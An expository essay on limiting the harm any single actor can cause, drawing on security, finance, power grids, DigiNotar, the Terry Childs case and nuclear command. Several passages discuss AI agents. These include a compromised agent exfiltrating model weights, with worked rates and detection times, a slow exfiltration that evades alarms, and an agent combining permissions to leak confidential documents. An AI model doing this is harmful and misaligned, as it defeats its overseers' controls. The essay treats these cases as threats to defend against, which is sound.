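# Limiting the damage that any one person, AI system or state can do

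## What it means to bound one actor's failure

Many systems depend on people and machines that could do great damage. A bank clerk can misdirect a payment, a reactor operator can switch off a cooling pump, and a network administrator can delete a company's records. Organisations protect themselves partly by choosing and training such people carefully, and partly by limiting how much harm any one of them can do alone, for example by requiring two signatures on a large cheque.

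The problem is to design a system in which no single actor can cause a loss beyond a chosen limit, whether that actor makes a mistake, falls under someone else's control or breaks its commitments. Computer security, nuclear power, the custody of nuclear weapons, aviation and finance all offer partial solutions. The problem also arises between states, where one party to an agreement may gain a great deal by breaking it, and more recently with AI agents, which take actions through software tools rather than only answering questions. A designer first sets the limit and finds out who could exceed it alone, then narrows what each actor can reach, splits authority over irreversible acts, keeps the barriers independent, and finally tests the result.

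### Actors, failures and losses

An actor is any person, organisation, state or AI system that can choose or cause an action. An actor commits an error when it means to do its duty but gets it wrong. It is compromised when someone else gains control of it or of its credentials (the passwords and keys by which machines recognise it). It defects when it deliberately breaches a duty or agreement. Any of these can cause the same damage. A deleted database looks much the same whether a tired engineer deleted it by mistake, a thief deleted it using the engineer's password, or the engineer deleted it in a rage.

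A loss bound is the largest loss that one actor can cause, whatever it does, under stated assumptions. It therefore cannot rely on the actor's good character or careful training, but it does depend on those assumptions, as a recent proposal for controlling AI agents shows. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, assumes that an attacker will take over some component and asks how much damage that component can then do. When one agent hands work to another in this scheme, the second can never access more than the first could, so an attacker who takes over an agent far down the chain gets only the authority that remains at that point. The proof holds only if the attacker cannot forge signatures, carry influence from one session into the next or take over the software that checks permissions, so the bound does not apply to an attacker who controls that software.

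Engineers often speak instead of a "blast radius", which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines as the resources and effects that one mistake or compromise can reach before the system requires a new authorisation. This is close to a loss bound, but a loss bound puts a figure on the harm, e.g. in money, lives or copied files. The book describes an organisation that lost a database and its backups together because both were within the same blast radius. A loss bound that counted those backups as protection would have been badly wrong.

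Actors are also easy to miscount. A trust domain is the set of people, machines and keys that fail together if one controller fails. In *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026) group together whatever shares administration, update authority, key ownership, organisational control or exposure to the same compromise. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *security domain* more narrowly, by administration under a single authority. Under either definition, a domain may not match a machine or a building, and two approval programs that one administrator can update belong to the same domain. Wu and colleagues point out that a second component adds no separation if the domain it is supposed to check can change its rule, fabricate all the inputs it accepts, disable it or bypass it. A bound on "one actor" therefore has to apply to a whole trust domain, because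 a single administrator may control what appear to be several actors.

A hypothetical AI laboratory employs 200 people and runs 1,000 AI agents, which write code, carry out experiments and handle routine administration. Its most valuable possession is a one-terabyte file of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the file has the model. Five staff members, the key holders, have the cryptographic keys that the laboratory requires for acts it cannot undo, such as sending the weights to an outside party. How many trust domains the agents make up depends on who can change their instructions. If a single administrator can rewrite the instructions of all 1,000 agents overnight, the agents make up only one trust domain.

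### Why prevention is not enough

Safety measures can make a failure less likely or limit the harm it does if it happens. Nuclear engineers use both kinds but put prevention first. In *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency explains that prevention is generally more effective and more predictable, because a plant's performance tends to deteriorate and become harder to predict once the plant has left normal operating conditions. The group still plans for prevention to fail at every stage, and its plans extend to emergency response outside the plant. In its view, no amount of effort can guarantee that an accident will stay within the conditions the designers prepared for.

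With many actors there is a further reason, and it is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that each of N actors fails in a given year with probability p, independently of the others. One actor gets through the year without failure with probability 1 − p, and all N do so with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one fails is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is 0.1% for each of the laboratory's 200 staff, each person fails on average once in a thousand years, but the chance of at least one failure among them in a year is about 18%. Over ten years it is about 86%. If the 1,000 agents fail at the same rate, the yearly chance for all 1,200 actors is about 70%. To reduce the yearly chance for the staff alone to 1%, the laboratory would have to make each person twenty times more reliable, at one failure in roughly 20,000 years. It could hardly confirm that it had succeeded, since ten years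 of records would cover only 2,000 person-years.

Limiting consequences means reducing L, the largest loss any one actor can cause. If each actor fails at most once a year, the expected yearly loss is at most N × p × L, or 0.2 L for the 200 staff. Halving either p or L halves this bound. But L also caps the loss from any single failure, and that cap holds even if the estimate of p is wrong, which matters because such estimates are usually poor for rare events.

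The formula assumes that agents fail independently, but 1,000 agents running on the same model are unlikely to, since an input that deceives one may well deceive the rest. For a given p, shared causes like this make it less likely that at least one agent fails in a particular year, but more likely that a large number fail at once (a common-cause failure).

### The unilateralist's curse

So far failure has meant falling short of a duty. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that the same arithmetic applies to actors who are loyal, competent and concerned only for the common good. In each of the paper's cases, any member of a group can take some step alone, the step affects everyone, and each member decides on his or her own judgement. In one hypothetical case, twenty nations can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate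 aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, one estimates that it would do more good than harm, and the planet cools. In a historical case, a grazier named Thomas Austin had a dozen or two rabbits brought to Australia in 1859. Many others there could have done the same but had not.

In the model, the step has a true value V*, which nobody knows. Each actor's estimate is V* plus a random error with cumulative distribution function F, and the actor goes ahead if the estimate is positive. When V* is negative, each actor wrongly goes ahead with probability p = 1 − F(−V*), and the chance that at least one of N does so is again 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and V* = −1, then p is about 16%. The chance that somebody takes the harmful step is then about 50% with four actors and about 97% with twenty, as in the aerosol case, even though no individual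 is biased towards action. The average of the estimates becomes more accurate as the group grows, but someone takes the step whenever the highest estimate is positive, and the highest estimate rises with the size of the group.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that actors in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone, by just enough to cancel the effect. One way is to require a higher estimate before acting. In a version of the model where true values are also normally distributed around zero, with standard deviation 1, an actor who is one of two should go ahead only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and one of four only if it exceeds 1. A majority vote among those able to act does nearly as well as perfect knowledge would. Even an arbitrary rule that the tallest person decides removes most of the loss, because it reduces the number of deciders to one. Requiring unanimous consent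 creates the opposite problem. The most pessimistic member decides, so the group forgoes good initiatives as reliably as it formerly undertook bad ones. Bostrom and colleagues mention the vetoes of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council as a possible example. Partly to avoid this problem, designers often require only some number k of the n parties to agree.

Bostrom and colleagues raise a historical objection to their own conclusion. Much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals who acted against the judgement of their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an internet forum, rejects the paper's conclusion because of the historical record. Bostrom and colleagues answer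 the objection by saying that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures, and that the curse may have done good in the past only by offsetting excessive deference to authority.

The objection seems weaker against a loss bound than against a general norm of conformity. A bound lets actors do anything, however unpopular, as long as the worst outcome stays below the limit. It does restrain them where a mistake would be both large and permanent, which may be true of leaking secret documents. Whoever sets the limit has to decide whether to allow leaks like Ellsberg's.

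### Chance and opponents

Errors happen more or less at random, whereas an opponent chooses where to strike. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) traces this difference to the assumptions that all engineering depends on. A bridge is safe as long as loads and winds stay within certain limits, but in security an opponent actively tries to make such assumptions false. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) adds that a fault that would be triggered by accident one time in a million may occur every time once an attacker controls the conditions that trigger it.

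Failures due to chance and failures caused by an adversary call for different measures. *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* (2026) considers a system with three possible failures, whose consequences are a, b and c and whose probabilities are p₁, p₂ and p₃. The risk from chance is the weighted sum p₁a + p₂b + p₃c. Against an adversary, the initial measure is the largest consequence, b, however unlikely it is to happen by accident. To take invented figures, suppose that each year the laboratory has a 10% chance of losing $1 million, a 0.4% chance of losing $20 million and a 0.005% chance of losing $1 billion. The weighted sum is $230,000 a year, and the billion-dollar loss contributes the least to it. An adversary who can cause any of the three will choose the billion-dollar loss, so the measure against an adversary is $1 billion.

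An opponent also changes the meaning of N. If an attacker sends a fraudulent message to all 200 staff, and each has a 1% chance of falling for it, the attacker has an 87% chance of getting in somewhere, perhaps within an afternoon. The attacker can also try again the following week with a better message. The average reliability of the staff gives the laboratory little protection, because the attacker needs to fool only the least careful of them. A loss bound is therefore based on the worst that an actor could do. Applying worst-case reasoning to every small harm would forbid almost all useful work, so the weighted sum remains the better guide for ordinary errors.

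### Least privilege, separation of duties and defence in depth

Computer scientists met this problem when many users began sharing one machine. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, observe that security has a negative aim, so proving that a system prevents all unauthorised use would mean showing that its builders had anticipated every possible threat. Penetration exercises on many systems of the day had all found ways in. Since nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious, which they presented as warnings rather than absolute rules. According to Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, least privilege and separation of privilege have become staples of security practice, while others, such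 as simplicity, have not thrived.

Least privilege is the rule that an actor gets only the access its current task needs. In an airline example from Saltzer and Schroeder, a reservation agent may make or cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply, but may not print the flight's passenger list. The rule limits the damage a dishonest or careless agent can do, though it doesn't make the agent more honest or careful.

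*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) restates the rule for AI agents, saying that their access should change with the task and not simply carry over from deployment. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies of four other countries, describes a hypothetical company that ignores this advice and gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, gains all the agent's permissions, and approves payments under the agent's name, so the logs look legitimate.

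*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) argues that least privilege is insufficient for agents because they can combine narrow permissions across workflows. In an example from Muruaga, an agent is allowed to read confidential documents and send external email. Each permission is reasonable on its own, but together they let the agent send the documents to a stranger. At the laboratory, an agent with read-only access to the weights and an open network connection could likewise send the weights to a stranger.

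Separation of privilege, as Saltzer and Schroeder call it, requires more than one party to contribute to a consequential act. Accountants call essentially the same thing separation of duties. The simplest form is a lock with two keys. Once different people hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open it, which covers error, compromise and defection. Saltzer and Schroeder's examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons. The protection works only while the keys are under separate control. Two key holders who conspire can open the lock, and so can one administrator who can issue both keys.

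Defence in depth means using several successive barriers so that one failure does not cause an accident. Poulat (2013), in *Successive evolutions of the Defence in depth concept*, adds that the levels should be independent and that all of them would have to fail before any harm resulted. At the laboratory, a cap on outgoing network traffic could be a second barrier around the weights, in addition to the key holders' consent, provided that whoever sets the cap cannot also issue the keys.

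## Setting the largest loss one actor may cause

A designer starts by listing the losses the system could suffer and sorting them by whether anyone could undo them. At the hypothetical laboratory, deleting experiment records is reversible if there is a backup the culprit can't reach. A fraudulent payment is reversible in a looser sense, because the laboratory may never recover the money but can earn or borrow more. Theft of the model weights is irreversible, because no payment or court order will reliably recover every copy.

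For each kind of loss, the designer then estimates how much the system could lose and still carry on. For reversible losses, this depends on reserves and how long they take to refill. Suppose the laboratory can lose $4 million a year without abandoning its main work, and each of its 200 staff fails independently once in a thousand years. A limit of $4 million per actor would leave nothing for a second failure in the same year, and the chance of two or more failures in a year is about 1.7%. A limit of $2 million leaves room for two failures, and the chance of three or more is about 0.1%.

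No reserve can make up for an irreversible loss, so the designer has to set the limit below the point where the damage becomes serious. For the weights, this might be 10 gigabytes, or 1% of the file, if a fragment of that size is of little use to a thief. If any loss would be intolerable, the limit is zero, and the designer has to make sure nobody can carry out the act alone.

### Rate, time and reach

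Many losses grow for as long as the harmful act continues. A working formula for the largest loss L is

L = r × (t_d + t_s), but never more than M.

Here r is the rate of harm. The detection time t_d runs from the start of the harmful act until someone able to respond knows of it, and t_s is the time they then need to stop it. M is the total harm the actor could cause.

Suppose a compromised agent can send the weights out at 100 megabytes a second, an alarm goes off after an hour, and staff need another half hour to cut the connection. The agent can send 540 gigabytes in those 90 minutes, more than half the file. Halving the connection speed halves the loss to 270 gigabytes, and so does halving the total time to 45 minutes. Halving only the detection time reduces the loss to 360 gigabytes, because staff still need half an hour to respond.

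If the alarm took twelve hours, the formula would give 4.5 terabytes, but the file holds only one. Even if the laboratory halved the speed or the time, the thief would still get the whole file. To save any of it, the laboratory would have to respond within about 2 hours 47 minutes or reduce M by giving the agent access to only part of the file.

To meet the 10-gigabyte limit with a 90-minute response, the laboratory would have to keep the connection below 2 megabytes a second. But when an opponent chooses r, t_d depends on that choice. A thief who sends only 0.1 megabytes a second may never set off an alarm designed for fast transfers, and would have the whole file in about four months. The laboratory therefore also needs a cap on the total each actor can send before someone renews that actor's authorisation. Some acts, such as publishing a password, are complete before anyone can react,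 and for these L equals M.

### Clearing houses and "cover 2"

Finance has numerical limits of this kind. A clearing house acts as buyer to every seller and seller to every buyer, so that traders still get their money if the other party goes bankrupt. When a member defaults, the clearing house bears any further losses on that member's positions until it disposes of them. CPSS-IOSCO's *Principles for financial market infrastructures* (2012), an international standard from central banks and securities regulators, therefore measures potential exposure until the clearing house has closed out, hedged or transferred the positions. The speed at which prices move corresponds to r, and the time needed to sell corresponds to t_s.

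Each member posts collateral, called margin, in advance. The EU's clearing regulation (EUR-Lex, 2025) requires margin to cover the losses from at least 99% of movements in exposure over a suitable period. The remaining 1% matters a great deal because members are most likely to default when prices move violently.

A clearing house also needs money for losses that exceed defaulting members' margin, and the "cover 2" rule sets how much. Members pay into a default fund beforehand. Under the EU regulation, this fund and the clearing house's other financial resources must together be enough to withstand the default of the two members to which it has the largest exposures, in "extreme but plausible market conditions". The fund alone must cover the largest exposure, or the second and third largest together if they add up to more. If three members would leave losses of €100 million, €70 million and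 €50 million beyond their margin, the fund must hold at least €120 million, and all the resources together must come to at least €170 million.

The CPSS-IOSCO standard requires cover 2 only for clearing houses that have especially complex risks or are systemically important in several jurisdictions. Others need only survive the default of their largest participant. Both requirements count a participant together with its affiliates, so a firm cannot appear smaller by splitting itself up. The standard also notes that no clearing house can feasibly cover every extreme loss.

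EU law also sets the order in which a clearing house covers a defaulting member's losses. It must first use the defaulter's margin, then the defaulter's contribution to the fund, then a set amount of its own money, and finally the other members' contributions. It may never use the other members' margin. Both the defaulter and the clearing house have a reason to be careful because they lose money before anyone else does.

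### The default at Nasdaq Clearing

In 2017, the Swedish clearing house Nasdaq Clearing amended its rules so that each of its default funds, together with resources such as the clearing house's own capital, would cover the two largest exposures. Within a year, a single trader's bet tested this arrangement. BIS's *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018) describes how the trader, a Norwegian named Einar Aas, had bet that Nordic and German electricity prices would converge. On 10 September 2018, weather forecasts and a change in German carbon policy made the prices diverge.

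The gap widened by €5.56 in one day. According to Nasdaq Clearing's *Further information regarding Member Default* (2018), the largest daily change since 2011 had been €1.60, and its margin model covered changes of up to about €4. The clearing house demanded more margin that day, Aas could not pay in full, and it declared him in default the next morning. It invited four members to bid for his positions in a closed auction. The sale left a loss of €114 million beyond the margin Aas had posted.

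After using up Aas's own money, the clearing house paid the first €7 million from its capital. The remaining €107 million came from the commodity members' default fund, which held €166 million. The clearing house did not use further layers of protection, including another SEK 200 million (about €19 million) of the company's capital. Cover 2 kept the clearing house solvent, but 94% of the €114 million fell on members who had nothing to do with Aas's bet. Each had to replace about 68% of its previous contribution by the following Monday, and all of them paid. Solsvik and Karagiannopoulos reported in *Nasdaq's Nordic clearing buffer almost fully restored after power trader's default* that any member that failed to pay would itself have faced default.

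Reuters' *High stakes* (2018) reported that the fund held only €74 million in March. Fortunately, Nasdaq Clearing raised it to €133 million in June and to €166 million on 1 September, ten days before the default. At the March level, the fund and the first €7 million would have fallen €33 million short of covering the loss.

The BIS notes that Nasdaq Clearing gave Aas a 50% margin discount on the assumption that German and Nordic prices would keep moving together, and required no extra margin even though he held a large share of a shrinking market. Ten years earlier, a London clearing house needed only about a third of the margin it held to unwind $9 trillion of interest-rate swaps belonging to the failed bank Lehman Brothers. Lehman's portfolio was far bigger, but it was more balanced and in a much larger market, so the clearing house could reduce the risk and sell over several weeks.

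In Aas's case, detection was quick, and the margin call went out the same day. Nasdaq, which called the price movement a "Black Swan", said that the clearing house had closed all his positions within 48 hours. But selling a large position quickly in a thin market can be expensive. *Spotlight on auction in €114m Nasdaq clearing blow-up*, in the trade magazine Risk.net, noted that the price movement had exceeded the margin model by only 39% and that people increasingly suspected the auction. *Hammer horror*, also in Risk.net, reported that members strongly suspected a mismanaged first auction of causing the €107 million loss they had to cover. The outside evidence does not settle how much the auction added. Even so, the working formula leaves out losses caused by stopping the actor, and a designer should add them wherever the emergency response does damage of its own.

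Nasdaq Clearing afterwards raised its margins, particularly on bets about price gaps, to move risk from the shared fund back to the owner of each portfolio. For 90 days it also put up an additional SEK 200 million of its own, to be used before the members' money. The Swedish regulator, Finansinspektionen, found serious deficiencies, including insufficient margin calls, and fined the clearing house SEK 300 million (*Nasdaq Clearing Aktiebolag receives a warning and an administrative fine*, 2021). An appeal court reduced the fine to SEK 250 million. Two days after announcing the fine, Finansinspektionen (2021) clarified that it had not established that the margin calculation error caused the 2018 losses. EU law now requires non-financial firms that want to become clearing members to show how they would meet their obligations in stressed markets. Euronext (2026) completed the transfer of the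 Nordic power contracts to its own clearing house in March 2026.

### Limits on a bank's exposure

Cover 2 requires a clearing house to hold enough money for a large failure, while banking supervisors also limit how large the exposure can become. The Basel Committee's *Large exposures*, a standard for internationally active banks, limits a bank's exposure to one counterparty to 25% of its Tier 1 capital, which is mainly shareholders' money available to absorb losses. The limit is 15% when regulators class both as globally systemically important banks. Under the 25% limit, a bank with $10 billion of Tier 1 capital can have at most $2.5 billion at stake with any one counterparty.

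The Basel Committee presents this limit as a backstop. Its main capital rules weight assets by risk and implicitly assume that a bank's portfolio consists of infinitely many tiny loans, so they do not protect the bank from the sudden failure of one very large borrower. The exposure limit applies to ordinary borrowers no matter how creditworthy they seem. For securities it holds for trading, the bank must assume it would recover nothing if the borrower failed.

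Much of the standard concerns who counts as one counterparty. A bank must treat two borrowers as one if either controls the other, and it must presume control when one holds more than half of the other's voting rights. It must also treat them as one if financial trouble at one would probably spread to the other, for instance because both depend on the same source of funding. If a third party guarantees a loan, the guaranteed amount counts towards the bank's exposure to the guarantor. When a bank invests in funds or similar structures and cannot identify the underlying assets, it must generally count all these unknown exposures together, as if they were to a single client. The laboratory could likewise treat all accounts whose controller it cannot identify as a single actor until it learns who controls them.

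The limit does not apply to exposures to governments and their central banks, so a bank can lend a government more than the bank's entire capital. It also does not apply to lending between banks within a single day, or to clearing-related exposures to approved clearing houses. The Basel Committee exempted lending within the day to avoid disrupting payments.

### The N−1 rule in power grids

Power grids have a comparable rule that does not involve money. The EU's rules for operating the transmission grid, also on EUR-Lex, define the N−1 criterion: if the grid loses one element, such as a line or a generator, the rest must be able to stay within safe operating limits. Operators simulate a list of possible failures by computer. If they find that one of them would leave them unable to keep the grid in its normal state, the grid is already in an "alert state", even though nothing has broken.

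Operators also need spare power immediately after a large loss. Continental Europe has traditionally sized its fast reserve for a sudden imbalance of 3,000 megawatts, the worst combination of outages that operators expect, according to ARERA (2025), the Italian energy regulator. *Methodology for performing the probabilistic dimensioning of FCR in CE synchronous area*, from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, adds a target that the reserve should fall short no more than once in 20 years.

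N−1 covers the loss of any one component, but one actor may control many components. A grid that can lose any single line may still collapse if a control-room operator, or someone using the operator's password, switches off ten lines. To turn N−1 into a loss bound, a designer would have to remove everything that one trust domain controls and check whether the rest would keep working.

### Losses without a price and failures that coincide

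Financial limits work partly because money is replaceable. Nasdaq Clearing's members refilled their fund within a week, but no fund could undo a death or make stolen model weights secret again. A designer can state limits on such harms in physical units, as grid operators do with megawatts, which at least makes the limits possible to check. Somebody still has to judge how many gigabytes or lives the system can bear to lose, and stress tests based on past prices are little help with that. The Basel limits also exempt governments, and limiting what a state can do requires different tools.

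The rules also protect against only a few failures at a time. Four borrowers at Basel's 25% limit could wipe out a bank's Tier 1 capital if they failed together and repaid nothing. Cover 2 accounts for the failure of only two members. The EU grid rules classify several failures at once separately, as "exceptional" if they share a cause and "out-of-range" if they do not.

Arrangements for sharing losses can also connect the parties they protect. CPSS-IOSCO warns that pooled funds make members more dependent on one another. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, warns that clearing houses have many members in common and that failures may spread through these shared members. However, *The Impact of CCP Liquidity Demands on Clearing Members Under Stress* (2025), a paper from the US Treasury's research office, applied stress scenarios to 11 major clearing houses and six large American members, and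 found that the members could meet the liquidity demands on them, although these were substantial.

If a system can absorb a total loss C, and k actors might fail before it recovers, each actor's limit should be no more than C/k. The laboratory's $2 million limit comes from C = $4 million and k = 2. If a shared cause could make all 1,000 agents fail together, k would be 1,000 and each agent's limit would be $4,000.

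## Finding who could cause that loss alone

A loss limit is of little use until the designer knows who could exceed it. Job titles and lists of permissions are a poor guide because they leave out people who could cause the loss without being authorized to. For example, a technician who maintains the payment software could send millions of euros alone, even if the head of the payments department needs a colleague's approval to send any money.

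A better method is to work backwards from the harmful act. The designer first describes the act as a single event, such as "a complete copy of the model weights reaches a machine outside the laboratory". "Misuse of the weights" would be too vague to trace, and "the release program sends out the weights" would be too narrow, because it leaves out a thief who copies a backup.

The designer then lists every route to that event, including routes that nobody meant to create, and breaks each route into conditions. Some conditions must all hold (a request and an approval), and others are alternatives (approval by either of two managers). The designer assigns each condition to the trust domain that controls it. Each route then gives a sufficient coalition, a set of domains that can together cause the event without anyone else's consent. The designer discards every coalition that contains a smaller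 one, which leaves the smallest sufficient coalitions. If any of these has only one member, that member can cause the loss alone.

Nuclear engineers draw similar diagrams, known as fault trees, to find the smallest combinations of breakdowns that would cause an accident.

### The formal definition

Wu and colleagues define sufficient coalitions formally. Let a be the act, w a feasible route to it, and Req(w) the set of trust domains that the route requires. A coalition X has "execution authority" over a, written EA(X, a), if it includes all the domains that some route requires:

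EA(X, a) if and only if Req(w) ⊆ X for at least one feasible route w.

A coalition X is minimal if EA(X, a) holds and no smaller coalition within X has execution authority over a. A coalition with execution authority keeps it when members are added, so the minimal coalitions are enough to work out all the others that have it.

A route may begin with steps that change the system, such as installing new software, resetting a password or switching off a check. Req(w) includes whoever controls those steps. In one of the paper's examples, domain C sends commands to a machine that produces digital signatures, and domain B checks the commands and signs. Domain A does neither, but it can install maintenance software and sign with it, so the minimal coalitions are {C, B} and {A}. Someone who looked only at the normal procedure would wrongly conclude that every signature needs two parties.

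### Five domains that became three

Wu and colleagues all work for Chengdu Havenlon Security Technology, which also funded the research. Their most detailed example is the company's own signing device, which ordinarily requires five trust domains to produce a signature. A Linux computer sends the command, a user and an online service each sign it, a component called the Arbiter checks both signatures, and a secure chip produces the final signature.

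However, the Linux computer can also replace the certificates that the Arbiter uses to check signatures. Anyone who controls that computer could install their own certificates and sign as both the user and the online service. That leaves only three domains: the Linux computer, the Arbiter and the secure chip.

Even a count of three domains may be too high. The Arbiter applies a fixed rule, and after the replacement the Linux computer can supply everything the rule requires. Wu and colleagues still count the Arbiter and the chip because both must be running, and conclude that the Linux computer cannot produce a signature alone. But they also warn that treating an automatic component as if it had a choice makes a coalition look larger than it is. If the chip makes no independent check, an attacker who controls the Linux computer only has to let the other two components work normally. In that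 case, counting only the domains that an attacker must control would reduce the number from three to one.

The analysis covers one snapshot of the device's software and does not establish whether devices in use have the same weakness. Outsiders cannot check, because the company has not released the code. But employees have little reason to invent a flaw in their employer's product.

### Hidden routes at the laboratory

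Suppose the laboratory lets the weights leave only if three of its five key holders approve. Its managers believe that no fewer than three people could send the file out. A map of the routes might look like this:

| Route | Conditions that must all hold | Smallest coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Official release | Three of the five key holders approve | Any three key holders |
| Software update | Someone installs a release program that skips the approval check | Release administrator |
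| Backup | Someone restores last night's copy on another machine and decrypts it | Backup administrator |
| Account recovery | Someone resets three key holders' accounts and approves in their names | Help-desk administrator |
| Emergency access | Someone enters the server room and opens the safe containing the emergency password | Security guard and duty manager |

Three people could each steal the weights alone, and another two could do it together. The routes that a single actor could use tend to be in updates, backups, account recovery and emergency access, because organisations create these to keep working when the normal procedure fails. Account recovery has to work without the password, and emergency access has to work when the usual approvers are unreachable. An organisation may guard the official route closely but give little thought to these others.

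Agents' permissions may create more ways to cause the loss. If one administrator controls all the agents needed for one of these, and it needs nothing else, that administrator could also cause the loss alone.

Any three of the five key holders can release the weights through the official route, which gives ten possible groups. If one key holder is also the backup administrator, the six groups that include her are no longer minimal, because she can release the weights from the backups without the other two. The laboratory could encrypt the backups so that only three key holders together can decrypt them. The backup route would then require the backup administrator and three key holders, so it would no longer add a minimal coalition, because the three can already release the weights without her. The designer still has to ask who could recover the new encryption key.

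Each harmful act needs its own map of who could do it alone, because a change that protects against one loss can make another easier to cause. For example, an extra backup of a model's weights makes them harder to destroy, because a saboteur has to delete one more copy, but it also gives a thief another place to steal them from.

### DigiNotar

When a browser connects to a website, it checks the site's identity using a certificate, a digital file issued by a company called a certificate authority. In 2011, browsers generally accepted a certificate for any website from any authority they trusted, so a single authority could issue a certificate that made a fake Google site pass as real, without Google's consent.

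DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, had elaborate controls on its normal procedure. *Black Tulip* (2012), the security firm Fox-IT's report on its investigation for the Dutch government, describes them. Two people had to approve a request before an employee in a separate room processed it. An authorised employee also had to activate the signing key with a smartcard and a PIN. The servers were in a room that opened only after a hand scan and another PIN.

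An intruder avoided most of these controls by coming in through the network. The approvals came before a request reached the certificate servers, which signed requests automatically if the right key was active. Someone who controlled a server therefore needed only an active key. DigiNotar had apparently left some keys active, since several servers were automatically signing lists of cancelled certificates.

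According to Fox-IT, the intruder first broke into DigiNotar's outer network on 17 June 2011, reached the part containing the certificate servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. The intruder took over all eight certificate servers. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but knew its list was incomplete. Attackers used one of them to intercept traffic meant for Google from about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September.

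The intruder could also hide what had happened, because DigiNotar generally kept its logs on the same servers. Fox-IT found evidence of tampering. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend mapping separately who controls the records of an act. DigiNotar discovered some false certificates on 19 July and cancelled them, but it missed the one for Google. That certificate came to light on 28 August, 49 days after the intruder created it, when a user posted a warning from Google's Chrome browser, which made extra checks on Google's own certificates. *Operation Black Tulip*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, criticises DigiNotar for not immediately reporting the attack to its customers or the authorities.

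Certificate authorities can still issue certificates without a site owner's consent. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that an authority named Fina issued twelve certificates for one of the internet company's addresses without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them. Cyber Security News reported that Windows and Microsoft's Edge browser trusted such certificates by default, and that those from May 2025 came to public attention only four months later. Certificate transparency, the practice of recording new certificates in public logs, can speed up detection only if someone reads the logs. Cloudflare learned of the problem partly through a mailing list devoted to the practice.

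### Terry Childs and San Francisco's network

An actor can also cause a loss by refusing to act, if every group able to carry out some necessary task includes that actor. A designer should therefore map essential tasks as well as harmful ones.

San Francisco built its FiberWAN computer network so that traffic could bypass a failed router, but the network had no similar protection against losing its principal engineer, Terry Childs. The California Court of Appeal's *People v. Childs* (2013) describes how he became the only person who could administer the network.

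At first, several engineers had access to the network's settings, and Childs's assistant also knew the password. Childs changed the password and moved the backup settings off a shared server (on his manager's instructions, he testified). He turned off password recovery on the devices in city departments. He could not turn it off on the core routers, but he kept their settings only in temporary memory, so the restart needed for password recovery would have erased them. On 8 July 2008, he disabled the routers' console ports, the physical connections that engineers use as a last resort. The next morning, he restricted access to a single computer.

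When managers reassigned Childs that same day and asked for the passwords, he gave them false ones. The network kept running, but for 12 days the city could not change, repair or extend it. The city postponed maintenance on a building's power supply for fear of erasing the network's settings. Childs, by then in custody, gave the passwords to the mayor through his lawyer. The city spent $646,000 on consultants and used staff time worth another $220,000. A jury convicted Childs, and the court sentenced him to four years and ordered him to pay nearly $1.5 million in restitution.

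Childs's manager, Herbert Tong, had known for over a year that only Childs had access. He avoided a confrontation because he feared that Childs would work less, and he hoped to finish the network within six to nine months. He also thought the city could fall back on password recovery, but he never tested it and didn't know that Childs had moved all the settings into erasable memory. When Childs took extended leave, he gave Tong a sealed envelope that he said contained the passwords, and Tong later returned it unopened.

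Childs said he was protecting the network from managers who were careless about security. He had a point about the final meeting, where managers asked him for the passwords while colleagues listened over a speakerphone. Three experts testified that this was unwise. But the city could have kept the passwords secret and still given them to a second engineer, as it did after it regained control.

### The president's power to order a nuclear launch

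A map may also reveal a power that an organisation has chosen to let one actor use alone. Wu and colleagues do not think such powers are always unacceptable. The best-known example is the US president's authority to order the use of nuclear weapons without the agreement of Congress or the defence secretary.

The president needs many other people to carry out a launch order. Military officers check the president's identity code and pass the order to launch crews, who work in pairs so that no officer can launch a missile alone. General Robert Kehler, a former commander of US nuclear forces, told the Senate in 2017 that officers could refuse an illegal order. But crews train to carry out a valid order within minutes and have little opportunity to judge whether it is lawful. The more automatically they obey, the closer the president comes to being able to cause the loss alone.

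The main argument for sole authority is speed. A missile from Russia would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine could take much less. After the military had detected an attack and briefed the president, the president might have less than ten minutes to decide. If a second person had to agree, an enemy could try to prevent retaliation by killing that person or cutting communications, and might be less afraid to attack. Sole authority also keeps the decision with an elected civilian. After the bombing of Nagasaki in 1945, President Truman ordered the military not to use any more atomic bombs without his express permission.

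Critics reply that one person could start a nuclear war by mistake, in a rage or while mentally ill. In November 1979, data from a training exercise made American warning computers display a false warning of a massive Soviet attack. In the last weeks of Richard Nixon's presidency, Defence Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying out unusual presidential orders. He had no clear legal power to add this check, and nobody can know whether it would have worked.

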